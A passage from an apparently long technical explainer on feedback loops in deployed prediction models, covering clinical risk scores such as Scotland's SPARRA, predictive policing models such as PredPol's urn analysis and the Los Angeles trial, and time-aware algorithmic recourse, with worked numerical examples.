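Liley and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives general conditions for both patterns. It assumes that each model estimates the current risk exactly, and that the population, the doctors' responses and the causes of the outcome do not change between epochs. Risk must vary smoothly with the attributes, and treatment must increase smoothly with the score and lower the risk. The next score is then a decreasing function q(z) of the current score z, and exactly one score satisfies q(z) = z.

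If the slope of q at that score is below −1, the scores never settle there unless they start there, and they end up alternating between two values. (The theorem includes a slope of exactly −1, but some curved responses do converge in that case.) The scores converge if

√(k₁k₃) + √(k₂k₄) < 1

over a range that they cannot leave. Here k₁ and k₂ limit how strongly treatment responds to the score, for recorded and unrecorded attributes respectively, and k₃ and k₄ limit how strongly the risk responds to those attributes. With a single recorded attribute, the left side is simply the product of the two largest responses. If a one-unit change in the score moves the attribute by at most 2, and each unit of the attribute changes the risk by at most 0.25, the product is 0.5 and the scores converge. Like the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, this one requires the data to respond only weakly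 to the model. It does not cover the cut-off example, because treatment there jumps at 0.5.

Even a small change in treatment can prevent convergence if the risk is sensitive enough to it. In one example from Liley and colleagues, the untreated risk is 0.5 and a score of z is followed by a score of 1 / (1 + (1 + z)⁸). The scores run 0.5, 0.04, 0.43 and 0.06, and never settle at the self-confirming value of about 0.19, where the slope is −1.05.

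Convergence also doesn't guarantee that doctors' effort goes where it helps most, even though the self-confirming scores perfectly predict risk after doctors act on them. Liley and colleagues consider two equally common kinds of patients, with untreated risks of 27% and 73%. The average risk is 42.8% under the self-confirming scores, but it would be slightly lower, at 42.3%, if doctors gave the same total amount of treatment only to the high-risk patients.

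### A better method can perform worse

Feedback can also make switching to a better method look like a mistake. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, the first model is a crude one that assigns a risk of 0.733 to patients whose two attributes sum to more than zero and 0.2 to everyone else. The second is a logistic regression, which has the correct form for the untreated risk.

| Model and setting | Average error |
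|---|---|
| Crude model, no score in use | 0.124 |
| Logistic regression, no score in use | 0.056 |
| Logistic regression, while doctors act on the crude score | 0.197 |

Doctors in this simulation shift their effort towards patients with high scores. They lower the changeable attribute by 1.4 for patients with a score of 0.733, while it rises by 1.8 for patients with a score of 0.2. The actual risk then jumps wherever the crude score does, and a smooth logistic curve cannot reproduce these jumps.

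A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 might keep the crude model. Liley and colleagues recommend comparing both methods on data from the same epoch, which helps show whether the new method or the doctors' response caused the loss of accuracy.

### What successive scores reveal

As with the lender that retrained its model, the first few scores can reveal how strong the feedback is, and from that the hospital can calculate the untreated risk. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that three successive models are enough if the average outcome is a fixed part plus a constant multiple of the prediction in use. For the scores 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375,

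multiple = (0.375 − 0.45) / (0.45 − 0.3) = −0.5

untreated risk = 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

Real scores contain sampling error. If each score is estimated from 1,000 patients with the same record, the standard error of the multiple is about 0.15. The standard error doubles with each further epoch because the differences between successive scores halve.

The calculation also requires time-invariance. If better medicine lowers the untreated risk to 0.5 just before the last of the three scores, that score is 0.275, and the same formulas wrongly give a multiple of −1.17 and an untreated risk of 0.8. Hardt shows that one cannot distinguish feedback from such changes using successive scores without further assumptions. This is a serious limitation, since hospitals retrain largely because medicine and patients change.

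Hardt's main result is that retraining can settle even under strong feedback if the training penalises large predictions. A penalty δ divides the right side of the update by 1 + δ, and the predictions converge if the multiple is smaller than 1 + δ in absolute value. Suppose the multiple is −1.5 and δ is 1. The next score is then (0.6 − 1.5z) / 2, and the scores settle at 0.17. At that point the patients' actual risk is 0.34 and their untreated risk is 0.6, so the stable score estimates neither and would mislead a doctor who read it as a probability.

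Settled scores can rank patients in the wrong order. Patients with an untreated risk of 0.6 and a multiple of −0.5 have a settled score of 0.4, while those with an untreated risk of 0.5 and a multiple of −0.1 have a settled score of 0.45. A doctor who treated the highest-scoring patients first would start with the second group, who have a lower untreated risk and benefit less from care.

### Scotland's emergency-admission score

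SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland has calculated version 3 every month since 2012–13 for almost the entire population, without retraining it. General practitioners can look up their patients' scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) presents version 4, trained on the records of 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018, when doctors already had version 3.

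Version 4 ranks patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.799 compared with 0.781. Of the 50,000 people each version scored highest, about 4,000 more in version 4's group later had an emergency admission or died.

The developers could not measure how much version 3 had changed these records, because they could not observe the health system without it. Their concern comes from the causal graph. If a risk factor raised version 3 scores and prompted extra care, it may look less dangerous in the data used to train version 4. Version 3 was less affected by this problem, because earlier versions covered under 30% of the population.

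Ideally, a GP would act on version 3 first and then on version 4, which estimates the risk that remains after doctors have responded to version 3. The developers considered this impractical and proposed showing GPs the higher of the two scores. In the linear example, this rule would keep the score at 0.6 instead of letting it fall to 0.3. The developers found that the rule slightly worsens both the ranking of patients and the match between predicted and actual risk.

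The rule is a reasonable precaution, but it can only raise the score. If a new treatment lowers everyone's risk, the score still cannot fall below the old version 3 estimate. Both versions may also be too low if the untreated risk has risen since 2012 and extra care hides the rise. Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated project page, says version 4 will soon replace version 3 but does not mention the rule, so it is unclear whether GPs will see the combined score.

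Retraining less often gives feedback fewer chances to build up. Liley and colleagues trained a test model on data up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of performance through 2017, as long as they recalculated each person's score from current records. But Version 3 was in use throughout, so the test could not show whether the untreated risk had changed.

### When a harmful score still ranks patients well

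Hospitals often judge a deployed model by its AUC, the measure of ranking used above. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the AUC can improve because the model harms patients.

The main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital reserves it for patients likely to survive at least six months. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The new rule therefore withholds the treatment from the patients it would help.

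Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The rest have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy, but 20% without it. The hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy and now gives it only to patients with a predicted chance of survival above 50%. The six-month survival rate falls from 50% to 40%, while the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

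More generally, van Amsterdam and colleagues consider two kinds of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The new rule changes the treatment of only one group, so a rise in the AUC means that the gap between the groups has widened. Whether this is good depends on whose treatment changed:

| New rule | Earlier practice | Whose treatment changes | If the AUC rises, the rule was |
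|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Patients with a poor outlook lose it | Harmful |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Patients with a good outlook gain it | Beneficial |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Low-risk patients lose it | Beneficial |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | High-risk patients gain it | Harmful |

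If the AUC falls, each conclusion in the last column reverses. In their simulations, some harmful rules raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects were not extreme.

The last row is closest to an emergency-admission score that prompts extra care. If the care works, high-risk patients' admission rate moves closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower AUC would be ending a successful programme. The table assumes two groups whose sizes stay the same, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for judging past deployments that nobody evaluated properly.

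They also examine calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. They prove that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect, for each kind of patient. Unchanged calibration is therefore a sign that the model is useless for treatment decisions. The self-confirming score of 0.4 is consistent with this result because it matches the risk only while in use. In records from before any score, the risk was 0.6.

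A loss of calibration shows that something changed but not whether patients benefited. In the radiotherapy example, 20% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% now survive, but the prediction would be just as wrong if 60% did. With more than two kinds of patients, harm to some and benefit to others with the same score could also cancel out. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that US and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mainly on predictive performance. Their results suggest that regulators should also ask for data on treatments and patient outcomes.

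### Deployment as a variable in the graph

Hospitals need a way to compare outcomes with and without a score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, represent this comparison by making deployment itself a variable. Call it R, with R = 0 for no score, R = 1 for the current model and R = 2 for a retrained one. The score affects the outcome only when R is 1 or 2. Three quantities then have exact definitions:

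- The deployment effect is E[Y | do(R = 1)] − E[Y | do(R = 0)].
- The retraining effect is E[Y | do(R = 2)] − E[Y | do(R = 1)].
- The baseline risk is E[Y | X, do(R = 0)], which is what a warning score should usually estimate.

Boeken and colleagues prove that none of these is identifiable from attributes and outcomes recorded under a single value of R. Recording what doctors do can solve the problem. If the score affects outcomes only through an action A, such as extra care, and no unrecorded factor influences both A and Y, then

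P(Y = 1 | x, do(R = 0)) = Σ_a P(Y = 1 | x, a) × P(a | x, do(R = 0))

This is the g-formula for a single step. The hospital can estimate the first factor from records made while the score was in use. For the second, it needs to know how often doctors would act without the score, but it does not need data on patient outcomes without the score.

Suppose that patients with a certain record have a 70% risk of admission without extra care and a 20% risk with it. With the score, doctors give extra care to 80% of them, so 30% are admitted. If doctors would give extra care to only 20% without the score, the baseline risk is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, or 60%.

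Boeken and colleagues suggest finding that 20% by asking doctors, before they see the score, what they intend to do. Before deploying a model, a hospital could instead show the score to a doctor who is not treating the patient and record what that doctor would prescribe.

The method still needs overlap, which Boeken and colleagues' simulation lacks. In it, doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above one half, which lowers the average rate of bad outcomes from about 0.5 to 0.03. A retrained model then gives these patients low risk scores, so they go untreated and the rate returns to about 0.5. Boeken and colleagues report predicting both changes in advance. But nobody received treatment before deployment, so records from that period contain no information about its effect. The predictions must rest on extrapolation by the regression or on other information.

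### Choosing a remedy

A hospital can observe the baseline risk most directly by keeping a hold-out group of patients whose doctors do not see a score. These patients can receive the same treatments as other patients, and the hospital trains each new model only on their records. In the linear example, every new model would estimate 0.6. The group can be a small share of a large population. One per cent of the people in the SPARRA data would be about 48,000, of whom roughly 4,300 would have an emergency admission or die within a year.

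If using the score lowers a patient's risk of admission from 0.6 to 0.3, the hold-out group will have 30 more admissions for every 100 such patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual justification for clinical trials does not apply here. Trials depend on equipoise, or genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. A hospital that knows its score helps also knows that withholding it puts patients at a disadvantage, and there is no reason to maintain a score that does not help. The argument for a hold-out group is that everybody's scores may become less accurate without one.

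How a hospital chooses the group affects both the ethics and the data:

- A random sample of patients represents the population best, but asking for consent would make it less representative because some people would refuse.
- Randomly chosen hospitals or districts treat everyone in one place alike. Care then depends on where people live, and a few districts may not represent the country.
- Volunteers give consent, but they differ from other patients, so a model trained on their records may be wrong for everyone else.

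Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out group defensible for SPARRA, because the outcome is usually not imminent and the score is only a small part of a GP's decision. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, because a missed warning could be fatal and patients are too ill to give meaningful consent. But retraining may especially need a hold-out group for such a model, since feedback is likely to be strong when doctors respond to alerts quickly and effectively.

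Recording treatments avoids withholding anything from patients, and Liley and colleagues prefer closer observation to a hold-out group where it is feasible. Chislett and colleagues doubt that it often is, because doctors combine the score with their own judgement, so nobody can say how far it influenced a decision, and because most UK health services lack the systems to record every intervention. The first objection matters less for the method of Boeken and colleagues, which requires a record of the action but not of how much the score contributed to it. The more serious problem, noted in the background section, is that doctors act on unrecorded impressions. Scotland also lacks the necessary data, because its health service does not collect GP records centrally, apart from prescriptions.

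Liley and colleagues also suggest fixing the response to the score in advance, for example by stopping a certain drug whenever the score exceeds 50%. Analysts then know which action each score led to. But doctors lose discretion, and regulators may treat the rule as a medical device that needs approval.

A randomised rollout instead tests whether the score improves outcomes. If every practice receives the score on the same day, analysts can only compare the periods before and after, so they cannot separate the score's effect from the time trend. Suppose there are 10 admissions per 100 people in the year before, and admissions are falling by 1 a year for unrelated reasons. The next year there are 9, and the score appears to have prevented one admission even if it did nothing. If practices start at different times in random order, analysts can compare practices with and without the score in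 the same month. In this example, if the score did nothing, they would find a rate of about 9 admissions per 100 people a year in both groups.

Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, used such a design to test PRISM, an emergency-admission score in Wales. They divided 32 general practices with 230,099 patients into 11 clusters and introduced the score to the clusters in random order. They report that emergency admissions rose by 1%, attendances at emergency departments by 3%, days in hospital by 3%, and health service costs by £76 per patient.

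As in the US school trial, the result includes the effect of training. A payment scheme also required practices to review high-risk patients once the software arrived. For the two highest-risk groups, the adjusted effect was a slight fall in admissions on the original scale but a rise on the logarithmic scale that Snooks and colleagues used for their main results.

Theorem 1 assumes that a higher score leads to a lower risk. If a higher score instead led to more admissions, the feedback in the linear example would reverse. For example, if the new score were 0.6 plus a tenth of the old one, the scores would be 0.6, 0.66 and 0.666, and would settle at about 0.667. They would not alternate, and predictions would match outcomes, so the hospital's routine checks would not reveal that the score was causing some of the admissions it predicted.

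A staggered rollout is easier to justify than a permanent hold-out group, because every practice eventually gets the score and nobody yet knows whether it helps. However, the comparison ends when the last practice joins, and no unscored patients are left to provide data for later retraining. A health service could also stagger the switch from one version to the next. It could then measure the effect of retraining while still scoring every patient, but it still would not observe the untreated risk.

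## Police patrols: when the decision determines what is recorded

In predictive policing, software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur, and the police patrol the places with the highest forecasts. Some crimes enter the record only when an officer is there to notice them. Unlike a hospital score, which changes its training data by changing what happens to patients, a patrol can therefore change the data without changing anything else.

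The time-lagged causal graph needs separate variables for crime and recorded crime. Let Y_t be the crime that happens in a district on day t, X_t the record that the software reads that morning, and D_t the patrol.

```
       Y_1 -------> Y_2
          \            \
X_1 -------> X_2 -------> X_3
 |         /  |         /
 v       /    v       /
D_1 ----     D_2 ----
```

Today's crime and today's patrol determine what the police add to the record, and the record determines tomorrow's patrol. The graph has no arrow from patrols to later crime, which amounts to assuming that patrols neither deter nor provoke crime. Patrols still affect later patrols through the record, along the path from D_1 through X_2 to D_2. This feedback loop fits the ML-model loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification.

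Lenders know which outcomes are missing from their data because they know which applicants they refused. Police have no such list of undiscovered crimes, so a low count of recorded crimes can mean either little crime or few patrols.

The company PredPol built its forecasts on a model of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted rate in a district at time t is

μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where μ is the district's baseline and the sum runs over the times t_i of past recorded crimes. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at rate ω. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a critic's explanation of why the analogy fails. Seismographs are everywhere, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens, but patrols are not.

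### Drug crime in Oakland

To test such software against actual crime, researchers need a measure that does not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated how many drug users live in each grid square of Oakland, California. They applied people's answers about drug use in a 2011 national health survey to a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

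Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the rest of it. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. If police had followed its predictions, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

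These forecasts used the historical records, which the simulated patrols could not affect. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes in each flagged square and fed the result into the next day's forecast. The gap between the predicted crime rates of flagged squares and other squares grew larger than it was without the added crimes.

Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home, and that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than selling, and that most drug use happens indoors. She and Isaac chose drug crime because an independent survey of it exists. The racial comparison depends on the estimated locations of drug users, while the feedback result depends on the assumed 20% and not on those locations. Motherboard's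 *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland's police had turned the software down, so neither result describes a real deployment.

### An urn with two kinds of balls

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the loop to one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn represents the record:

1. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, marked A or B.
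2. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols that district and puts the ball back.
3. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the district's crime rate, and adds a ball for that district if so.

If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and each district starts with 10 balls, the chance that today's patrol adds a ball is 0.5 × 0.10 = 5.0% for A and 0.5 × 0.11 = 5.5% for B. If A then happens to reach 12 balls while B still has 10, these chances become 5.5% for A and 5.0% for B, so the next recorded crime is more likely to come from A, even though A has less crime.

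In the long run, B overtakes A, because the odds that the next recorded crime is in B are always 1.1 times B's odds in the existing record. In an accurate record, B's odds would settle at 1.1 to 1. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of patrols going to the district with the higher rate approaches 100%, however small the difference. If the rates are equal, the share settles at a random value whose average is the starting share, so a district that starts with 60% of the records because of past patrols keeps getting 60% of the patrols on average.

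The theorem gives the destination but not the speed. Ignoring chance, A's count grows in proportion to B's count raised to the power 10/11, which makes the drift very slow when the rates are close. Starting from 100 balls each:

| Patrols so far | Balls for A | Balls for B | Share of patrols to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 15,300 | 811 | 1,000 | 55% |
| 155,000 | 6,580 | 10,000 | 60% |
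| 13.4 million | 433,000 | 1,000,000 | 70% |

Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4% of them. At one patrol a day, B's share would take over 400 years to reach 60%. For districts this similar, an imbalance inherited from earlier policing matters far more than the runaway effect. With rates of 10% and 20%, B would have 91% of the patrols after about 58,500 patrols.

Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day and deleting each record with a probability of 1% a day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the area with the higher rate, which should have received 56.7% of them.

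### Discounting crimes that patrols were likely to find

The urn model goes wrong because it counts discovered crimes without adjusting for how often the officer patrols each district. Ensign and colleagues correct this with a second draw. After discovering a crime, the officer draws another ball and adds a new one for the patrolled district only if the second ball belongs to the other district. Discoveries are therefore less likely to be recorded in a district that the officer was more likely to patrol.

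If 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, they discover about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. In the raw counts, A appears to have eight times as much crime. The correction keeps a tenth of the discoveries in A and nine-tenths of those in B, which leaves 9 and 9.9, the correct ratio of 10 to 11, but discards four-fifths of the data. Dividing each count by the probability of a patrol gives 100 and 110, the same ratio, without discarding any data. The doubly robust estimator for loans uses the same kind of weighting.

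The correction works on the data alone, so a police department could apply it without access to the software's internal workings. Ensign and colleagues tested the correction by running 300 year-long simulations of PredPol's algorithm on the Oakland data. The uncorrected forecasts varied widely between runs and did not approach the true ratio, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it, though still with a lot of noise.

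### Crimes that residents report

Residents report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports add balls for both districts every day. Let w be the weight of residents' reports in the record and 1 − w the weight of patrol discoveries. If both kinds of record match the true crime rates, λ_A and λ_B, with λ_B the higher, A's share of patrols settles at

(1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − κ λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B) )

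where κ = w(λ_A + λ_B) / ((1 − w)(λ_B − λ_A)). The rest of the patrols go to B:

| Crime rates in A and B | Share proportional to crime | No reports | Reports weighted 10% | Reports weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 62.4% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 100% | 91.1% | 73.2% |

Reports prevent a complete runaway but leave an error, which is larger when the districts differ more. Ensign and colleagues remove this error by applying their correction only to discoveries and giving full weight to reports from the district without a patrol.

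How much the feedback loop matters depends on the type of crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, while officers on the scene report only about 6%. Burglary forecasts rely mostly on reports from victims and witnesses, but drug possession rarely has a victim to report it.

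Reports are not a neutral measure either. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hotspots than their true crime warranted. This error can occur without feedback, and correcting for patrols does not remove it. Residents are also more willing to report crimes if they consider the police legitimate, according to research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025). If patrols change that opinion, the graph needs another arrow, from D_t to later reports.

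### What the records can identify

A department that logs its patrols can divide discoveries by visits. This identifies the discovery rate in every district that patrols visit, provided that they do not choose days when they expect more crime than usual. In the urn model, the officer visits both districts at random, so the data are enough to compare their rates, although the urn does not use them that way. Even so, the department would need about 15,000 visits to each district to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 10% from one of 11%.

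Without reports from residents, the discovery rate in a district that nobody visits is not identifiable. Software that always sends the patrol to the district with the highest recorded count creates such unvisited districts. If district A has 101 records and district B has 100, the patrol goes to A, A's count can only grow, and B is never visited again. The correction cannot help because the probability of a patrol in B is zero. Reserving some patrols for randomly chosen districts would restore overlap, but it would also send officers to places with low forecasts.

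Even a perfect log of visits gives only the rate at which officers discover crime, not the rate at which crime occurs. The discovery rate is the crime rate multiplied by the chance that an officer notices and records a crime. A discovery rate of 10% could mean that a crime occurs on 10% of visits and officers find all of them, or that one occurs on 20% and they find half. The data determine only the product of the two factors, just as they determine only the sum a + bk in the industrial controller. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate, and they warn that their solution may fail otherwise. Separating crime from detection requires an outside measure, such as the health survey in the Oakland study.

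### The Los Angeles trial

The urn and the Oakland study are models, but *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides evidence from actual patrols. It analyses a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, an algorithm and a human analyst each marked 20 boxes, 500 feet on a side, where they expected burglary, car theft or theft from cars. Officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it. The trial produced 510 usable days.

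Across the divisions, the ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70). Total arrests did not differ significantly either. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days:

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
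|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's better forecasts, since its boxes also contained more reported crime and arrests per crime did not rise significantly. This is plausible for crimes that the public mostly reports. But the crime count also comes from police records, so if extra patrols led officers to record more crimes as well as make more arrests, arrests per crime might not rise.

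The ethnic comparison inside the boxes is also imprecise. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. With so few arrests, the data are compatible with the algorithm's share being anywhere from about 4 percentage points lower to 17 higher. The published article by Brantingham and colleagues discloses that two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol and were among its directors, which gave them a stake in the result.

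The design could not detect long-run feedback because it randomized D_t each day and compared arrests on the same day. Any crime that officers discovered on an algorithm day entered the department's records and was available for both maps the next morning. A growing bias in the records would affect both kinds of day, so the comparison would largely cancel it. To measure the loop, the department would have to assign each division to one method for years and track crime with an independent survey. The comparison with analysts also cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods.

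In addition, the algorithm used reports of property crime, for which the urn model predicts a weak feedback loop. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue. Their result is therefore compatible with the Oakland simulation.

The trial also provides evidence about the missing arrow from patrols to crime. With the algorithm's maps, crime fell by a statistically significant 7.4% at the average amount of patrol time. If patrols deter crime, reports fall where officers go, which counteracts the loop.

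Semsar and colleagues simulated the long-run effects of predictive policing in Baltimore, with the software retraining on the crimes officers discovered. Over 300 days, PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate on average than traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with high past crime. However, both methods developed feedback, and PredPol's bias grew faster. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city's records and cannot be determined from the causal graph.

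### Such systems in 2026

Stand-alone predictive policing products have become less common in the United States. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, the year Santa Cruz banned predictive policing. PredPol was later renamed Geolitica, and SoundThinking then took over its clients. SoundThinking now includes forecasts in a wider set of police software. The European Union has banned systems that predict crimes by profiling individuals, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

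Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall* (2026) reports that the Home Office plans to invest £115 million in AI across all 43 police forces in England and Wales. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists West Midlands Police's knife-crime forecasting model as already deployed, and warns that feedback is most likely for offences that officers discover through stop and search.

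## Advice to rejected applicants: when the required change takes time

A refused loan applicant can often change something and apply again, whereas residents of a heavily patrolled district can do little about a crime forecast. Algorithmic recourse means telling a rejected applicant which changes would reverse the decision. In its simplest form, a program searches for the easiest change θ to the applicant's attributes x for which the decision rule would approve x + θ.

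Knowing what would have reversed a decision does not always help an applicant next time. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) gives the example of a student who fails a multiple-choice exam. Changing two answers would have earned a pass, but to pass a retake the student needs to learn about derivatives and integrals. Advice also has to account for how attributes affect one another. For example, someone who takes a better job usually earns more without any separate effort. A causal graph therefore represents following advice as an intervention on one or more attributes, with effects that spread along the arrows.

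### A degree that comes too late

Some of those arrows have long lags. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a master's degree takes years to complete and raises a salary only after a further delay. They draw an applicant's age, income and debt ratio once per time step. A similar graph for a three-year degree looks like this:

```
Degree begun -----------------------------+

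v
Income 0 --> Income 1 --> Income 2 --> Income 3 --+

+--> D_3
Debt 0 ----> Debt 1 ----> Debt 2 ----> Debt 3 ----+
```

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose yearly income exceeds their yearly debt payments by at least $30,000. An applicant earns $40,000 and pays $14,000, which leaves $26,000, so the bank refuses the loan and recommends a degree that would raise income by $5,000. That increase would be enough today, but the degree takes three years, and rising interest rates add $1,000 to the applicant's yearly debt payments each year.

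| Step | Debt payments | Income left without the degree | Income left if the degree's gain applied at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 26 | 31 |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 | 29 |
| 3 | 17 | 23 | 28 |

At step 3 the applicant has the degree but misses the threshold by 2. Advice calculated for step 3 would have been to gain 7. If the bank has also retrained its rule and now requires 31, the required gain is 8 instead of 7.

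The bank could recalculate its advice at step 3 and ask for another 2. But if the applicant needs a year to earn it, debt payments rise by 1 in the meantime and the bank refuses again. De Toni and colleagues therefore reject recalculation as a solution.

Advice that changes only the measured attributes, as in the feature loop from the background section, is more likely to stop working after the model is retrained. De Toni and colleagues imagine a university that favours applicants whose families own many books. If many applicants bought books just to get in, a retrained model would probably give books less weight, and later buyers would gain little. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) treats people's responses to advice as a case of performative prediction and gives conditions under which a stable solution can be computed efficiently, assuming the causal model is known.

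### When safety margins fail

De Toni and colleagues model each attribute as a function of present and past attributes plus fresh noise, and they assume no hidden common causes. The function may change over time, for example because of inflation, but the link between attributes and outcomes is time-invariant, so the bank can keep the same rule. They treat a degree as a single soft intervention that adds θ when the person graduates, which leaves out any income lost while studying.

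They prove that if the attributes are stationary, meaning that their averages and correlations do not change over time, the best advice for today is also the best for any later date. But the proof uses population averages, and an individual's attributes can drift even when the population's do not. Suppose scores average 0, the cut-off is 3, and each person's distance from the average halves at each step, apart from noise. An applicant with a score of 2 needs 1 more point today. Three steps later, the applicant's expected score is 0.25, so they need 2.75 more points.

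Robust advice adds a safety margin by asking for a change that would still work if the applicant's attributes were slightly different. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend and some delay will make the advice fail. The proof constructs a trend that exactly cancels the advised change. The result therefore shows that nobody can choose a safe margin without knowing the trend, not that a given margin will fail in practice. In the example, a margin of 3 on top of the original shortfall of 4 is just enough at step 3 but too small at step 4.

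They also limit how far the result of following advice can change if the bank retrains a linear rule:

average change in the rule's output ≤ k√d × (average change in its weights + average change in the attributes)

Here d is the number of attributes, and no attribute or weight is larger than k in size. (The printed theorem omits k√d from the second term, but the proof includes it.)

### Advice based on a forecast

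Their algorithm replaces the fixed margin with a forecast:

1. Simulate a sample of the states the applicant might be in when the change takes effect.
2. Find the state in which the current advice works worst.
3. Adjust the advice to work better there, with a penalty for costly changes.
4. Repeat until the advice works for every sampled state, gradually weakening the penalty.

De Toni and colleagues tested this on simulated systems with known equations and on three more realistic data sets: Adult (census records), COMPAS (criminal defendants) and Loan (simulated applicants modelled on German credit data). They added trends to the realistic sets, such as falling income, and the algorithm had to learn the equations from the first 50 steps. The table shows the share of people for whom the advice worked, averaged over ten runs. It compares the algorithm with whichever method that ignores time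 did best at that step.

| Data set | Step | Best method that ignores time | Forecast-based advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Adult | 100 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| COMPAS | 60 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS | 100 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Loan | 50 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Loan | 60 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Loan | 100 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

The clearest gain was on the Loan data, although the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 at step 100. The forecast-based advice there included raising income, which was trending downward, while the other methods left income out. On COMPAS, the algorithm underestimated the trend and fell behind. With an exact forecast, its advice worked for everyone on both data sets, so the forecast is its main weakness. The COMPAS test is also artificial because the only attribute the advice could change was the number of prior offences, which nobody can reduce.

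The decision rule stayed the same throughout these tests, so they don't measure the effects of retraining. They also don't show how real applicants would fare. Banks hold records of people who reapplied, but De Toni and colleagues note that these records are usually proprietary.

### Arrows with waiting times

Beretta includes time in the cost of advice. In a time-weighted causal graph, each arrow carries a number for how long its effect takes. The cost of a change is then

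effort + λ × waiting time

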